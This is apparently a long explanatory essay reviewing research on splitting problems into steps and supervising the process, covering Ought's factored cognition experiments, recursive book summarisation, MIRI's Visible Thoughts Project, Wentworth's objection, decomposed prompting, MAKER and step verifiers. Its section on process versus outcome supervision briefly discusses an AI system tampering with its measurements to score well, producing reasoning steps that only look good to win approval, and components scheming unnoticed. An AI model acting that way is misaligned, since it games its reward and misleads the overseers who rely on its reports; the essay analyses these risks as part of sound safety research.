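The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the verdict depended heavily on whose estimate counted. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, and the 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, so a single sceptical judge could cause a true claim to be rejected. With the 50th percentile, one sceptic mattered much less, but more false claims were accepted. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and the average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, including those with false claims.

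Rejecting a tree for one bad step makes errors compound, as they do in a model's written solution. If the steps of a true claim passed or failed independently, a recall of 0.42 over about four steps would mean each step passed about 80 percent of the time. Deeper trees would have more steps, so the judges would have to become more reliable to keep recall the same.

Some of the mistakes came from the small steps. Ought examined nine false claims that its method accepted when it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that part of the claim lacked evidence. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Its supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Details throughout the review made it clear that they were adults, including that one was a college graduate.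 But no short quotation settled the matter, so the second expert had no good way to rebut the claim. More judges wouldn't have helped, because none of them could see the review.

Ought acknowledged other flaws in the experiment. The experts knew its purpose and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded the judgments of those who said this had influenced them. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read than depth-1 judges. Even with that advantage, depth 2 didn't clearly beat depth 1, and the case for factored cognition depends on deeper trees doing better.

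Ought hoped to try depth-5 trees and claims about whole collections of books. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought said that the findings of its early factored cognition experiments had "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method or the choice of task was at fault.

### Summarising books

OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, tried decomposition on a much larger task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were far too long for its context window. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins these summaries into longer texts for the model to summarise, and repeats this until only one summary is left. The model also sees earlier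 summaries from the same level for context on the story so far.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written. Someone working near the top of the tree read only the model's summaries of smaller parts instead of the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each example would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect from people who had read the whole book. This is an example of scalable oversight, because the model's work on small tasks helped people supervise it on a large one.

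They tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15 percent got a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he means a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

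The checking procedure makes this kind of error hard to catch. People judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so someone checking the next level up would have seen the marriage proposal as part of the source. The false claim about high-school activists went unnoticed for much the same reason. Wu and colleagues also point to mystery novels, in which a small detail becomes important only later, and to love or resentment that builds too slowly to appear in any one chapter's summary. They acknowledge that decomposition could be "fundamentally limiting" for tasks like this.

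However, someone who doubts a fact in the final summary can often trace it down through the tree of intermediate summaries to the original passage, which they couldn't do if a model had summarised the book in one go.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) wanted a model to write down its thoughts as it worked, so that people could watch and change them. MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project used text adventures in the style of AI Dungeon because language models were already fairly good at them and a human author could describe the thinking behind each turn.

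In MIRI's example, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout and asks a friend, Lior, what it was. Before writing Lior's reply, the author notes that the shout came from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who is attacking a zombie, and that Lior recognizes Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. Lior then says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. Without the notes, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had kept track of what Lior knows.

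MIRI planned to train a model in two modes. In one, it would write the next thoughts from the story so far, and in the other, it would write the next piece of story from those thoughts. The test was whether an observer could predict what would happen next from the thoughts, and whether editing the thoughts would change the story in a controlled way.

MIRI wanted about 100 adventures of 1,000 turns each, with around 250 words of thoughts per turn. It estimated that these would total 30 million words and take 20 years of authors' time to write. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and $1 million for a batch of 100.

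Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, didn't have much hope for alignment plans that rely on readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence about whether such thoughts were possible. He also thought it plausible that GPT-3 couldn't use the data at all. MIRI had first tried the project in private, partly because it might make models more capable, and went public when the work proved too slow. By March 2023, it had withdrawn the $20,000 prizes and was offering $10 per turn for new adventures. It closed the project in May 2024.

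Within months of the announcement, Wei and colleagues got models to write out their reasoning by putting eight examples in a prompt. The word problems they used didn't require anything like an author's thoughts about a plot, but getting models to write out steps no longer seemed to require a dataset that would take 20 years of work.

### Supervise the process or the outcome?

Ought gave its most general argument for small steps in April 2022, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It places AI systems on a scale from outcome supervision to process supervision, with most somewhere in between. At the process end, developers divide the work into steps that people understand and train each step to do its own job well.

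For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn to recommend whatever had led to high profits in past cases. A process-based adviser would learn to recommend what a careful human supervisor, using AI tools to examine the options, thought was a good idea before the results were known.

Ought had two reasons to prefer the second kind. First, some important questions have no results to learn from, or none that arrive in time. Someone who wants to predict the effects of a policy 30 years from now can't check thousands of past answers. People often rely on process in such cases. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood its parts and the plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes do it.

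Ought's other reason is a danger that Christiano and colleagues described in 2018. A powerful system trained to get high scores may eventually tamper with the measurements if that is easier than doing the job. A component trained only on its own small task, by people who understand what it is for, has less opportunity to tamper.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because people still have to judge the steps, and a system trained to win their approval could learn to write steps that only look good. Someone raised a similar worry in the 2022 question-and-answer session, asking why the parts wouldn't be misaligned themselves. Ought replied that smaller models are less likely to be scheming unnoticed, and that narrow tasks are easier to specify and test. These are reasons to expect less risk, but they fall well short of justifying the essay's phrase "safety by construction".

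#### The advantage of end-to-end training

The essay acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one measure. Developers can start with a system of well-understood parts and raise the final score by adjusting all of them together. But the parts then stop doing the jobs that people gave them, and soon nobody can understand them separately. Ought adds that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones.

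Ought hoped that process-based systems could resist changes that would improve results but make the system harder to understand. If one part proposed such a change, another could reject it. A commenter on the forum version of the essay asked why a system's operators would want this rule when they would be under strong pressure to improve results. Another commenter replied that the operators might worry about how an opaque system would behave in unfamiliar situations. The first commenter also suggested that process-based systems have a more practical advantage, since developers can reuse general-purpose parts in many products and save on training costs.

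The pressure Ought described has been strong. Developers of reasoning models reward them for correct answers, so this training is closer to the outcome end of Ought's scale, even though the models write out their steps. By August 2022, Ought no longer expected to avoid end-to-end training completely, but argued that reducing it would still help.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that the approach was a dead end. He called his argument a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, but it is a serious one. The ideal version of Ought's thought experiment is a bureaucracy of unlimited size, in which each person works for a few minutes and passes the rest down. Real bureaucracies are full of decent people trying to help, and they still work badly because coordinating people is hard. If there were a good general method for dividing intellectual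 work, companies would have a strong incentive to use it.

Wentworth gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected them to write a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law would. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a designer who could program did much better than a designer and a programmer working together.

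He accepted that some work divides well, as on a production line. But dividing work is a general strategy for alignment only if nearly every part of the problem divides well, and so do the parts of those parts. A single part that nobody can split could block the rest.

#### The relay experiment

Wentworth's experimental evidence came from another of Ought's projects, in which people solved programming puzzles in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes and then left notes and code for the next. Ought counted 98 people who signed up and 281 attempts. Participants solved four of the 40 puzzles. One participant had told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that puzzles got solved when someone ignored them and did the whole puzzle alone.

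*Solving math problems by relay*, a later account of the experiment, is less bleak. In the comments, one participant describes opening a ten-page document and needing their full ten minutes to read it. But the same person made good progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The account still reports that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone. One of the organisers thought the experiment didn't show much about factored cognition, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the poor results.

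The relay is weak evidence against iterated amplification in particular. The players worked in a line rather than a tree, most of them were strangers, and some couldn't have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time. The SAT sessions are better evidence because the questions were easy for one person. Those sessions showed that dividing the work made it many times slower, but not that it made the questions impossible.

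#### Replies to Wentworth

Several people replied that copies of an AI system would differ from office workers in ways that matter:

- They would share the same goal, so nobody would distort information to get credit or protect a job.
- Developers could work out a detailed procedure once and train every copy to follow it, while a company has to teach each new employee.
- There could be far more of them. If each copy can ask two others, 100 rounds of amplification correspond to a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

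Wentworth answered the first point by saying that small companies have plenty of coordination problems even when everyone wants the same thing. In a very large tree, persuasive messages could also spread upwards whether or not they were true, without anyone intending to mislead. He accepted the second point, but said that researchers should be testing it with people if so much depended on it. He didn't accept the third, because bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow.

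Before anyone played the relay, one of the people who disagreed with Wentworth had predicted that it would go badly, with a slowdown of more than 50 times on one puzzle. Both sides expected people with ten minutes each to struggle, so the result didn't distinguish between their views as clearly as Wentworth suggested. They disagreed about whether that was much evidence about trained copies of a model.

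Wentworth makes the stronger argument about whether problems in general can be split. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that splitting them would work, and neither Ought's experiments nor the book summaries showed that it does. Wentworth's objection matters less for problems that already have clear steps, such as school mathematics, where a person can often check one line without knowing the whole solution.

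By the time of this exchange, Ought had moved from experiments on people to building Elicit, a research assistant that divides its work between language models. Ought described those models as barely good enough to replace crowd workers.

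## Did splitting a problem into separate model calls work?

In Ought's early experiments, people did all the small tasks. In July 2020, an AI Dungeon user tried giving such tasks to GPT-3 instead and described the attempt in a forum post. The user wanted to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means solving a problem by first solving a smaller version of it. One copy of GPT-3 returned the first number in the list, and another kept a running total.

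GPT-3 suggested part of this plan, but the user did most of the work. The user told GPT-3 that the answer involved two steps, and prompted it again when it explained the first step badly. The user also wrote the examples for both copies and corrected mistakes within the conversation. In the full run, GPT-3 twice gave something that wasn't an answer, and the user sampled again. GPT-3 managed small sums but struggled with larger ones. A commenter said that the most widely shared demonstrations tend to hide how much a person has put into the prompt, but saw only a little of that here.

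Copies of GPT-3 could do the parts of a split task, at least with a patient user. But the post doesn't show that splitting helped, because the user didn't report how often a single copy could add up the same list.

### EleutherAI's arithmetic experiment

EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-J, compared GPT-3 with and without this kind of help on program-generated arithmetic problems. Only the second of the experiment's three parts clearly used separate model calls.

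In the first part, GPT-3 evaluated nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. It wrote out its reasoning in one call, as on a scratchpad, copying the expression each time with one more operation done: (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, then −5 × 6, then −30. The prompt had ten solved examples. Depth is the minimum number of operations the model must do one after another.

| Depth | Written steps | Direct answering | Direct, with padding | Malformed solutions |
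|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 13.90% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 2.75% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 1.45% | 46.25% |

Writing the steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and more than ten times as accurate at depth 3. A padded version, which added spaces before the equals sign to give the model as many forward passes as writing the steps would, did slightly worse than direct answering. Wei and colleagues had tried rows of dots with LaMDA, which didn't help much either.

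#### Why accuracy fell so fast

If errors were independent and equally likely at each level, the depth-1 score would predict 44 percent at depth 2 (0.6635²) and 29 percent at depth 3 (0.6635³). GPT-3 scored 39 and 17 percent. Accuracy seems to have fallen faster than the pⁿ formula implies, though the comparison is rough because a depth-2 expression isn't simply two depth-1 expressions. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too complex for the model.

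The last column of the table suggests that malformed solutions could account for much of the extra decline. A malformed solution has the wrong number of steps or a step that a program can't read, often because the brackets don't match. At depth 3, nearly half the solutions were malformed. If no malformed solution reached the right answer, GPT-3 got 69, 53 and 32 percent of the well-formed solutions right at the three depths. Compounding from 69 percent would predict 48 and 34 percent for the last two, which is close. This isn't conclusive, because some malformed solutions may have ended in the right number anyway.

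EleutherAI also reports a "mistakes" figure of 34, 59 and 80 percent at the three depths, which it defines as the share of steps that are wrong, excluding malformed solutions. These numbers probably aren't error rates per step. If 80 percent of steps were wrong, fewer than 1 in 100 solutions would have three correct steps in a row, yet 17 percent of answers at depth 3 were right. The numbers are much closer to the share of final answers that were wrong (34, 61 and 83 percent).

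#### Functions that call other functions

The second part did split the work between calls. Each problem defines a function f, then g using two values of f, and h using two values of g. For example, g(x) might be 5 × f(x + 2) + 2 × f(x − 1). To find g(3), one call identifies f(5) and f(2) as the values needed, further calls compute them, and another combines the results. GPT-3 did both the splitting and the combining.

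| Depth | Separate calls | Direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Separate calls did better at every depth, but hardly well enough to be useful. Finding one value of h takes seven function values (one h, two g and four f), and a mistake in any of them usually makes the final answer wrong.

Even so, accuracy fell more slowly than it would have if errors were independent. If depth 1 means finding one value of f, the chance of getting two independent values right would be 0.22², or 4.8 percent, before any mistake in combining them. GPT-3 scored 5.7 percent. Both values come from the same function, so most of the successes may have come from functions with easy numbers.

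It's unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting. GPT-3 also wrote out its working inside these calls when a calculation needed several steps, and EleutherAI didn't test having it write out all the working in one call.

The example prompt that EleutherAI published also contains errors. One line gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44. Another turns 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 into 35 + 38 and still arrives at the correct total, 76. If the prompts in the experiment had the same errors, they taught GPT-3 to ignore the values it received from earlier calls, which would defeat the purpose of making those calls.

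The third part used MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems with five options each. GPT-3 scored between 20.8 and 22.5 percent, whether or not its examples included explanations, and guessing would score 20. Many of the explanations were badly written and often left out the important step. For instance, a problem might require knowing that distance is speed multiplied by time, but the explanation wouldn't mention it. MathQA required GPT-3 to find a procedure, which EleutherAI had already chosen for it in the other two parts.

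### Three prompting methods from 2022

Later researchers compared splitting with written steps as well as with direct answering. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model list easier subproblems and then solve them in order, with the earlier answers included in each new call. (This is a different team from the one behind *Reflection of Thought*.)

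One of their tests was Wei and colleagues' last-letter task, with lists of words instead of names. For "think, machine, learning", the model first gets "ke" from "think, machine", then adds "g" to make "keg". The examples in the prompt had two and three words. These are some of code-davinci-002's scores on longer lists:

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
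| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Eight examples in the chain-of-thought prompt instead of two raised its score on 12-word lists only to 38.4 percent.

The largest gain was on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. On the commands with the longest action sequences, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7 percent with least-to-most prompting and 16.2 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the least-to-most version included examples of how to break up a command, and those examples cover much of what makes long commands hard.

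On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the score rose only from 60.9 to 62.4 percent. Zhou and colleagues used a single call for this test, so it compares two ways of writing out a solution. Listing the subproblems first raised the score from 39.1 to 45.2 percent on problems of at least five steps but slightly lowered it on two-step problems.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had failed if a person wrote the subproblems. This suggests that finding the right steps was often harder for the model than carrying them out. But as they point out, breaking a problem into parts you can solve more or less solves it. Even good examples of how to split one kind of problem also don't carry over to other kinds, so examples with word problems don't teach a model how to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

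#### Selection-Inference

Saparov and He found that text-davinci-002 usually took valid steps in a proof but had trouble choosing useful ones. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) used separate model calls to choose a step and to carry it out. In the selection call, the model reads the question and all the facts, then picks the facts for the next step. In the inference call, it sees only those facts, without the question, and writes a new fact that follows from them. A program adds the new fact to the list, and the cycle repeats.

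Suppose the question is what colour Greg is. The selection step picks "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white", and the inference step outputs the rule that lions are often white. In the next cycle, the selection step picks that rule and "Greg is a lion", and the inference step outputs that Greg is white.

A version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75 percent on ten logic tasks with this method. The same model scored 41.32 percent with a chain of thought and 2.94 percent when it answered directly. Even the full Gopher, which is 40 times as large, averaged only 44.03 percent with a chain of thought.

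The 2.94 percent exaggerates the improvement, because an answer counted only if its wording matched exactly. When the small model could choose from a list of possible answers, it scored 57.31 percent without written steps, although guessing also does better on that kind of test. The comparison with a chain of thought is fairer, but the method's design helped somewhat there too. Selection could only pick from the listed facts, so it couldn't make any up. Creswell and colleagues also fixed the number of cycles in advance, so the model never had to decide whether it had finished.

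Selection was harder to learn than inference. Creswell and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model for each, using single reasoning steps from one set of logic problems. The inference model passed 99 percent accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and still did worse on problems that needed more reasoning steps, where choosing the first facts well takes planning.

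#### Decomposed prompting

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each kind of subtask its own prompt. A "decomposer" writes the next subquestion and the name of the prompt that should handle it. A developer can replace any of these prompts with an ordinary program, such as a search engine, or split its subtask further.

In one test, the model had to take the letter at a given position from each word in a name. For example, the fourth letters of "Herbert Alexander Simon" are "b x o". Text-davinci-002 had trouble finding the fourth letter of even one word, so Khot and colleagues split that subtask again, with one call to number the letters and another to pick number 4. The whole system scored close to 100 percent, even on names with more words than those in the examples.

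They also wrote out the same procedure as one long chain of thought, and it did worse, especially on longer names. This is the best evidence among the GPT-3-era experiments described here that separate calls can help beyond writing out the steps. Splitting may have helped partly because each separate prompt had room for more varied examples of its own subtask. That is still an advantage of splitting, since a single prompt has to fit everything in.

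Khot and colleagues also raised the score on GSM8K from 36 to 50.6 percent, but without splitting the problems. The original scoring program looked for a number after the words "answer is", so it missed correct solutions that ended in some other way, such as "8 packs of gum". They added a second call that read each solution and extracted the answer. That call was useful, but it left the reasoning unchanged. The starting score was also rather low, since Wei and colleagues had reported 46.9 percent for text-davinci-002 with a chain of thought.

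### Iterated decomposition at Ought

In all three methods, a person wrote the prompts and worked out why they failed. Ought tried to make that work more systematic while developing Elicit, its research assistant. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe the procedure:

- Start with a simple split and run it on questions with known answers.
- Look through the failures to find which call went wrong.
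- Fix that call by splitting it further, rewriting its prompt or giving it better information, then test again.

For the second step, they built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a free tool that records the input and output of every call. It displays the calls as a tree, so a developer can trace a wrong answer to its source even when a program makes thousands of calls.

They tried the procedure on questions about research papers, and measured the results on papers they hadn't used during development:

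| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Say how well participants kept to their treatment (adherence) | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers (Qasper) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In the "before" system, which Elicit already used, one model ranked the paragraphs of a paper and text-davinci-002 answered from the top one. So these gains are over a simple split, not over a single call. The closest comparison to a single call put the paper itself into the prompt and scored 30 percent on the placebo descriptions, slightly better than Elicit's existing system.

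#### What produced the gains

Finer splitting helped a great deal on the placebo task. The old system often missed the paragraph that mentioned the placebo, so it reported that the trial had none. The new system asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy on whether a trial used a placebo rose from 71 to 98 percent. The new system then answered from several of the most relevant paragraphs, which raised the number of correct placebo descriptions from 5 to 13 out of 20.

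Reppert and colleagues had also added steps that imitated their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, describe each one and check whether any looked like a placebo group. Using ICE, they found that these steps contributed almost nothing. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" identified the placebo trials with 94 percent accuracy, though it could describe the placebo only 10 percent of the time.

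The gains on the other two tasks came mostly from better parts rather than more of them:

| Version | Adherence | Qasper |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit's original system | 53% | 38% |
| Better choice of paragraphs | 61% | 55% |
| Better choice, then a step to remove unneeded paragraphs | 54% | 53% |
| Better choice, with examples of good answers | 70% | 69% |

The best version kept the original's two stages. The first used text-davinci-002 to judge whether each paragraph contained an answer, and passed on several paragraphs instead of one. The second was given examples of expert-written answers, so it learned to give figures where the paper had them rather than just report that compliance was good. The extra stage for removing paragraphs made the results worse. Another, which added missing context to each paragraph, left adherence at 54 percent.

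Splitting did make the faults easier to find. The original system's most common error on adherence was to say that a paper didn't mention it when it did. Reppert and colleagues traced all 51 of these errors to the stage that chose paragraphs, so they knew which stage to fix first. With a single call, they would have seen only that the answer was wrong.

But a person did the tracing and thought of the fixes, with the correct answers at hand. Nobody gave a developer the same amount of time to improve a single prompt, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting and how much from a skilled person's attention. The Qasper result is the most reassuring, because the method, which Reppert and colleagues had designed for medical trials, also worked on papers from another field.

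The researchers reported that splitting a problem into separate calls helped mainly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Newer models can read a whole paper in one call, so that advantage has probably shrunk.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as far as possible, making each step a separate problem. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

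In earlier tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, language models that wrote out the whole solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves. With more disks, their success rate dropped to zero.

Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

- A call receives the rules, the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position.
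- The program discards any response that is very long or in the wrong format, because those are more likely to be wrong.
- It keeps sampling responses until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and passes that answer to the next step.

Making a fresh call for each move also avoids the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, because no call includes a long history containing the model's own mistakes.

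#### How voting changes the odds

Suppose each response is right with probability p, and every wrong response gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting, because the wrong votes don't split. If p is above one half and the errors are independent, the chance that the right answer wins a step is:

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

To get the chance of finishing without an error, raise this to the power of the number of steps. For 1,048,575 steps:

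| Lead needed (k) | 99% of responses right | 99.9% of responses right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Without voting, even a model that gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right has no realistic chance of finishing the task. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes makes success almost certain. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks don't need many more votes per step.

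Voting works best on small steps, because two calls will often agree exactly on one move but almost never on a sequence of a thousand. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost of reaching a given reliability rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

#### The result

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, because it had the lowest expected cost among the company models compared. With k = 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

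The errors weren't fully independent, however. The model erred far more often on a few positions than on the rest, for no obvious reason, and one position took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious responses helped, since responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. But if a model gives the same wrong answer at a step most of the time, more votes make that answer more certain to win, and one such step in a million is enough to ruin the solution.

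#### Why this is a special case

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step, so the model had to follow instructions a million times but never had to work out what to do. They say this themselves, and separate "execution" from "insight" to study execution alone. A short program can also solve the puzzle, as they acknowledge, so a model that can write and run code wouldn't need MAKER.

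The puzzle also suits this method in other ways. The position of the 20 disks contains all the information needed for the next call, whereas Ought's judges approved a false claim about a film because the evidence against it was spread across the whole review. Every move is the same kind of task, so the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample before paying for the full run. A program can check whether two votes agree by testing whether they are identical, which wouldn't work for two paragraphs of a legal contract.

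Meyerson and colleagues say the central question is whether other important tasks can be split like this, and whether anyone can find the split at a reasonable cost. In a preliminary version of MAKER, some model calls generate ways to split a problem and others vote on them. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that problem already has a standard split, which children learn at school.

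## Did checking the steps make answers more reliable?

If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it solves about 59 percent of five-step problems. Suppose a checker reads each step before the model continues, rejecting 80 percent of wrong steps and no right ones, and the model samples every rejected step again from scratch. Out of 100 attempts at a step, 90 are right, 8 are wrong and rejected, and 2 are wrong but accepted. So 90 of the 92 accepted steps, or 97.8 percent, are right, and the model solves about 90 percent of five-step problems.

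That is a large gain from a checker that misses a fifth of the errors, and it takes only about nine extra attempts per 100 accepted steps. To see which assumptions matter, let p be the chance that an attempted step is right, c the share of wrong steps that the checker rejects, and f the share of right steps that it rejects by mistake. Then:

P(accepted step is right) = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c))

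| Checker | Accepted steps that are right | Five-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong steps | 97.8% | 90% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones | 97.6% | 89% |
| Rejects 20% of wrong steps | 91.8% | 65% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong steps, but the model repeats its mistakes | 90% | 59% |

Rejecting a correct step does little harm, because the model just tries again. Whether the attempts are independent matters much more. If the model gets one step in ten wrong in the same way on every attempt, the checker will eventually accept the mistake, and the whole gain disappears. A checker that always gives the same verdict on the same mistake would keep rejecting it, so the model would never finish, but the user would at least know. The checker also has to catch the mistakes this particular model makes. If it was trained on similar text, it may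 accept the same wrong steps, and the share it actually rejects could be closer to 20 percent than to 80.

The calculation also counts every correct step as progress. In logic puzzles, text-davinci-002 often went wrong by taking valid steps that didn't lead to the solution, and a checker that tests only validity would accept these steps.

A checker could instead judge each finished solution as a whole. If it rejected 80 percent of wrong solutions, 88 percent of the accepted five-step solutions would be right, almost as many as with step-by-step checking. With 20 steps, 41 percent of accepted solutions would be right if the checker judged whole solutions, and 64 percent if it checked each step. In this simple model, checking each step is worth the extra work mainly on long problems.

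### Choosing among 100 solutions

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues built a checker of whole solutions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems they also created. Contractors wrote the problems, sometimes starting from GPT-3's suggestions, and other workers solved them again to find mistakes. In a final check on a sample, the workers still disagreed on 1.7 percent of the problems. The set has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems.

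"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" first tested fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes, with each model giving one answer per problem. Extending the trend across model sizes, the paper estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, to solve 80 percent of the test problems. Alternatively, GPT-3 would need at least 100 times as much training data. These models already wrote out their steps, and the 6-billion-parameter model did far worse without them.

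So they trained a verifier as well:

- They fine-tuned a model, the generator, for two passes through the training problems. With more passes, its solutions became too similar to one another.
- The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one by its final answer.
- A second model, the verifier, learned to predict those labels from the problem and the solution.
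- For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model giving a single answer. The verifier therefore improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But writing 100 solutions for the verifier to check takes the smaller model roughly three times as much computation as the larger model needs to write one, not counting the checking itself.

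#### What the verifier had learned

It's less clear that this verifier checked the reasoning, since some of the solutions labeled correct in its training data had flawed steps. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on rough cues instead of working through the solution.

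One of their published examples fits that suspicion. Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff should get 80. The small model's verifier gave its highest score to a solution in which Jeff gets 400 dollars, which a person would immediately see is more than the total. The large model's verifier chose a correct solution.

Accuracy rose as the small generator wrote more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall. A larger set is more likely to contain a right solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. Letting the top few solutions vote on the answer helped, and with 100 solutions, three to five voters worked best.

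The estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters assumed a single answer from a fine-tuned model, and other methods soon made it irrelevant. A year later, Uesato and colleagues solved 87.3 percent of the test problems with a 70-billion-parameter model and a verifier. By 2023, GPT-4 solved about 95 percent with one answer per problem and no verifier.

### Labels for answers or labels for steps

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to write solutions, to find out whether it's better to supervise the final answer or the steps. In the outcome version, the model wrote many solutions, a program kept those with the right answer, and the model trained on them. This process was repeated for up to five rounds. In the process version, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people.

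They also trained an outcome verifier and a process verifier. The outcome verifier learned from final answers, as in 2021. For the process verifier, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. In every test, the system chose from 96 solutions, either by majority vote or with a verifier. Trace error again means wrong steps in a solution that reaches the right answer.

| How the model learned | How the system chose | Final-answer error | Trace error |
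|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From people's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From people's solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From people's solutions | Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two training methods produced almost the same number of wrong answers, although the outcome-based method needed people to supply only a few tokens per problem instead of a full solution. But a model trained only on final answers was much more likely to reach a right answer by bad reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

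The verifiers differed very little. The trace error estimates are also noisy, because the two people who judged the steps often disagreed. The process verifier's trace error was 3.5 percent, but it falls to 0.5 percent if an error counts only when both judges saw it, and rises to 6.5 percent if one judge is enough.

#### Why the outcome verifier did so well

The outcome verifier was trained without step labels, yet its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85 percent of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the verifier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

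The comparison also didn't fully separate the two kinds of training. There were so few labelled solutions that the process verifier was initialized with the outcome verifier's parameters, so it had learned from final answers too.

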